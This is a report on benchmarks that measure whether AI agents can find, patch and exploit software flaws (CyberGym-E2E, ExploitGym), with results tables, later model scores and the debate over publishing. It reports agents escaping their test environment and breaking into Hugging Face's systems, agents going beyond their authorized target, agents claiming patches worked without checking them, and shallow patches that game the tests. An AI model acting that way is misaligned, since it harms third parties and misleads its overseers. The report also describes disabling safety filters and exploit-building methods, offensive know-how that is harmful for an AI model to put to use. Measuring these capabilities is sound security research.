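The agent receives a project's code and the scripts for building and testing it. It must find a flaw, write a PoC and produce a patch. The agent succeeds only if the PoC crashes the original program, the patch stops that crash, and the patched program still passes tests written by the project's developers. Without those tests, an agent could pass by disabling the feature that contains the flaw. An AI agent helped find and set up the tests, and a human expert reviewed them.

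A further check shows whether the patch also stops the crash from OSS-Fuzz's original PoC. This isn't required for success, because a project may contain several flaws and the agent doesn't know which one the task is based on. In a patch-only version, the agent receives the original PoC and crash report and only has to fix the flaw.

The table gives success rates on all 920 tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10 per task.

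| Model and framework | Patch only | Found a flaw | Found and fixed a flaw | Fixed the original flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding a flaw was much harder than fixing one. GPT-5.4 fixed nearly every flaw for which it produced a working PoC, but it found none in about a third of the tasks. The flaw it fixed was usually not the original one. These other flaws are real, but the scoring lets an agent pass by finding whichever flaw is easiest.

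Opus 4.6 appeared weak mostly because of the $10 cost limit. Without it, the model's success rate rose from 37.9% to 62.6%, close to GPT-5.4's result. The framework mattered here too. On an earlier set of 615 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 10.6% of the time in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, which used much of its budget reading whole files. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2% when it retried its failed tasks with an explanation of what had gone wrong.

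Passing the tests does not guarantee a good repair. Shi and colleagues found that a small share of patches only added a check at the point of the crash, without fixing the underlying error. Berkeley RDI recommends human review of agents' patches for this reason in its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Some agents also claimed their patch worked without checking it.

The memorization test had a similar result to CyberGym's. Opus 4.5 did about equally well on flaws from before and after its cutoff. GPT-5.2's score fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Like the original, CyberGym-E2E focuses on memory errors in C and C++.

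Newer models have probably improved on these results. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a private benchmark for finding and patching flaws, the best system scored 80.36% in November 2026. Its tasks differ from CyberGym's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

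## Measuring whether AI agents can build attacks: ExploitGym and Wang's public views

A PoC shows that a program has a flaw, but a crash alone is seldom much use to an attacker. To turn a crash into an exploit, someone has to control what goes wrong. That requires knowing how the program arranges its memory while it runs, and often combining several small gains into a larger one. Some flaws can't be exploited at all. ExploitGym, a NeurIPS 2026 paper that came out in May, starts from the crash, which is where CyberGym's tasks end.

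### How ExploitGym works

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, collected 898 flaws that developers had already fixed:

- 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL
- 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers
- 193 in the Linux kernel

Most of the first group came from CyberGym. The team rebuilt those programs without sanitizers, because sanitizers would have stopped any exploit at its first memory error. The team also added flaws that people had found by other means, such as reading the code. These flaws had no PoCs, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the PoCs and the researchers checked each one by hand. Some kernel flaws came from Google's kernelCTF program with complete exploits, which the team cut down to inputs that only trigger the flaws.

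The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a PoC and a description of the flaw. By default it doesn't see the developers' fix. It can experiment on its own copy of the program, then attack a second copy in a separate environment. That environment contains a flag, a secret string that only code with higher privileges can read. Submitting the correct flag shows that the agent has run unauthorized code.

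Getting the flag alone doesn't count as a success, because old software often has several flaws and the agent may have used an easier one. Another AI agent therefore judges, from the record of the attempt, whether the exploit used the flaw in the task. When researchers checked 58 attempts by hand, GPT-5.5's verdicts matched theirs on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6's matched on 56. In both of its errors, Claude accepted an exploit that had used a different flaw.

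Each task can run with or without standard protections to measure how much they hinder an agent. Address randomization places code and data at unpredictable locations in memory. Stack canaries are secret values that reveal when a program has overwritten memory it shouldn't have. V8 has a sandbox that confines memory errors to a limited area, and Linux can restrict which parts of the kernel an unprivileged program can reach. The main tests ran without these protections.

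### Results

Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The last column shows how many of its successes each agent could repeat with protections on.

| Model | Flags | Successes | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Successes with protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
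| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 13.4%. The two were closer in the number of flags captured, because GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 through a flaw other than the one in the task. Usually an agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes it decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched for a new one, in a few cases by fuzzing the program. For a defender judging how serious a particular flaw is, successes are the better measure. Flags are a better measure of the danger, because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

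The three best models succeeded about as often on V8 as on ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. Mythos Preview succeeded on about 21% of the tasks in both groups, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on V8. Kernel tasks were clearly harder, with Mythos Preview succeeding on 6% and GPT-5.5 on 11%. Kernel memory is difficult to predict because many processes share it, and some kernel flaws depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control.

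Protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. Where they worked best depended on the model. With protections on, 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 V8 exploits still worked, but only 3 of its 12 kernel exploits did. For GPT-5.5, 3 of 27 V8 exploits and 8 of 22 kernel exploits still worked. The tests ran V8 on its own, without Chrome's further barriers, so even the V8 exploits that still worked did not take over a whole browser. In one case, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line PoC that crashed only the developers' debugging version of V8. It built a working exploit for the normal version in 71 minutes for about $16, but failed with protections on.

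A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacked the skill. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The main tests ran without the safety filters that companies normally apply. When the team switched OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of tasks, and it made no progress toward an exploit in the rest.

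A perfect score may also be impossible. Nobody has a known exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable.

### The effect of more time

The team ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 again with a limit of six hours per task. According to the graph that Wang and colleagues published, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours and 204 after six, and the total was still rising. Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16.

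Mythos Preview had 157 successes after two hours in the main test, but 127 at the two-hour point of the six-hour test. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Chance is one possible cause, because an agent may solve a task in one attempt and miss it in the next. Extra time raised the total from 127 to 204, or about 60%, and comparing 204 with the main test's 157 would understate that effect. The gap of 30 successes between two runs of the same model also suggests caution about small differences between models.

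Different runs solved different tasks. Together, the two-hour runs solved 190 tasks, and the six-hour runs brought the total to 239, more than a quarter of the benchmark.

### Scores of later models

Most later scores come from OpenAI. Neowin reported OpenAI's June figures, which included a model specialized for security work, in *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The July scores are from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), and the September scores are from its *GPT-6 Astra*.

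| Published in 2026 | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5, two hours | 13.4% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, two hours | 17.5% |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| July | GPT-5.5, two hours | 15.1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, two hours | 24.9% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, six hours | 33.7% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% |
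| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |

GPT-5.5's three scores range from 13.4% to 25.95%, so figures from different announcements are not comparable. The scores differ partly because the time limits differed, and partly because by August OpenAI was using its own new implementation of the benchmark, as it notes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Comparisons within one announcement are safer and still show rapid progress. Under the same two-hour limit, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 65% more tasks than GPT-5.5, a model less than three months older.

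Some of the progress may reflect models' familiarity with old flaws. OpenAI tested this on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd that uses 41 flaws in V8. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on a new version made from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder, and the original gives credit for partial progress, so memory may not explain the whole drop. But ExploitGym also uses old flaws, and its kernelCTF tasks come from a program that collects complete exploits with detailed explanations. The judge is supposed to reject copies of public exploits, but it would have trouble detecting that a model had learned from them.

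### A joint project with AI companies

Two groups had the idea for ExploitGym separately. In early February 2026, after discussions with researchers at Google, Nico Schiller's adviser at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany suggested testing whether the latest models could build exploits. Schiller had begun a prototype when one of CyberGym's authors gave a talk at the institute. "We discussed CyberGym and discovered that their team was also planning" a similar test, he told Decipher. The two groups worked together, along with researchers from UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University, and the paper came out about three months later.

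Wang is the first of the ExploitGym paper's 16 authors, seven of whom work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. According to a footnote, the academic authors developed the design and methods, while the companies commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. OpenAI describes its role as slightly larger, calling ExploitGym a benchmark that Berkeley researchers created "in collaboration with OpenAI and other frontier labs".

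The project would have been much weaker without the companies. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, and only the companies could switch off their filters. Testing was also expensive, with GPT-5.5's run costing about $31,000 at the paper's estimated prices.

But the companies also use the results to promote their models, and Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. Claude was the only judge for those two models, while the other models had two judges, with humans settling any disagreement. Claude's two known errors both favored the agent. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which would not change the ranking.

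The published accounts also disagree about the instructions. According to the ExploitGym paper, Mythos Preview received an extra instruction file that the other models didn't have. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), says that all models had identical prompts. Two of the five people who wrote that account also co-wrote the ExploitGym paper. The extra file may have made little difference, but an outside team can't check this without access to the model. Letting the academic team run every model, with the same judges, would have removed both doubts.

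### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The Decipher article appears to be Wang's only published interview. When he discusses CyberGym there, he talks about what agents can do, not who benefits. Opinions on who benefits come from papers he co-authored.

The fullest statement of Wang's views is *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Song, Guo and others. They argue that advanced AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Many of its abilities serve both sides, since a model that finds flaws for a developer can also find them for an intruder, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack. Attackers can also accept an unreliable tool if it lets them attack on a large scale. Defenders need reliable tools, and after repairing a flaw they still have to test the repair and get it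 installed everywhere. They recommend more detailed benchmarks and better AI tools for defense, and much of Wang's later work fits those recommendations.

The best evidence on the other side is that agents have generally been better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Song also co-authored, tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies or projects had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% and exploited 32.5%, and Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three other agents had closer repair and exploit rates. In Wang's own benchmarks, GPT-5.4 repaired 87% of the flaws in CyberGym-E2E when it received a PoC, but exploited only 6% of those in ExploitGym.

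Companies can add to this advantage by choosing what they train their models to do and who can use them. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 is nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them, a gap Anthropic attributes partly to avoiding direct training on offensive tasks. OpenAI gives approved defenders versions of its models with fewer restrictions.

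Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that much real damage comes from publicly known flaws that many users haven't yet patched. The patch itself helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can turn such flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. ExploitGym hides the patch by default, so in this respect its agents have less help than a real attacker would.

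The cost also favors attackers. Running GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym cost about $260 per successful exploit, including failed attempts. That figure is for targets without protections, and an attacker would still have to find a vulnerable system and reach it. But $260 is a small expense for an attacker who can use the same exploit on many systems.

ExploitGym therefore supports the 2025 paper's warning about the short term, though access to models matters as much as their ability. GPT-5.5 built 120 exploits without OpenAI's filters and none with them. Such filters protect only while the strongest models stay under their developers' control, and Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months of May 2026.

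AI models are also becoming more capable of attacking well-protected systems. In July, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably attacking such systems without human help. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, without its safeguards, could exploit previously unknown flaws in hardened browsers. Wang and his co-authors had warned in the ExploitGym paper against treating the unreliability of current agents as a lasting guarantee of safety.

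### The case for and against publishing

Berkeley RDI argues that defenders should now plan for attacks by AI agents, and that developers need tests like ExploitGym to decide on filters and access. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure its ability to build exploits. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes exploit building as one of the few remaining barriers to widespread automated attacks.

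To limit the risk, Wang and colleagues used only flaws that developers had already fixed, though this does not protect people who still run old versions. They also promised to disclose any new flaws under the same rules as in CyberGym.

The more serious objection is that a good test of attack skill is also good training material. ExploitGym offers hundreds of realistic tasks with a clear signal of success, which is what a developer would need to train a model to build exploits by trial and error. Withholding the benchmark would do little to stop the largest companies, which can build their own, but it might slow less capable groups. Releasing the results openly and the tasks only to vetted researchers would keep most of the benefit, but outsiders would find the scores harder to check.

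Running the benchmark is risky because it involves turning off capable models' safeguards and telling them to attack software. Decipher reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August, OpenAI was running ExploitGym in isolated environments with tighter security and strict monitoring. It also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.
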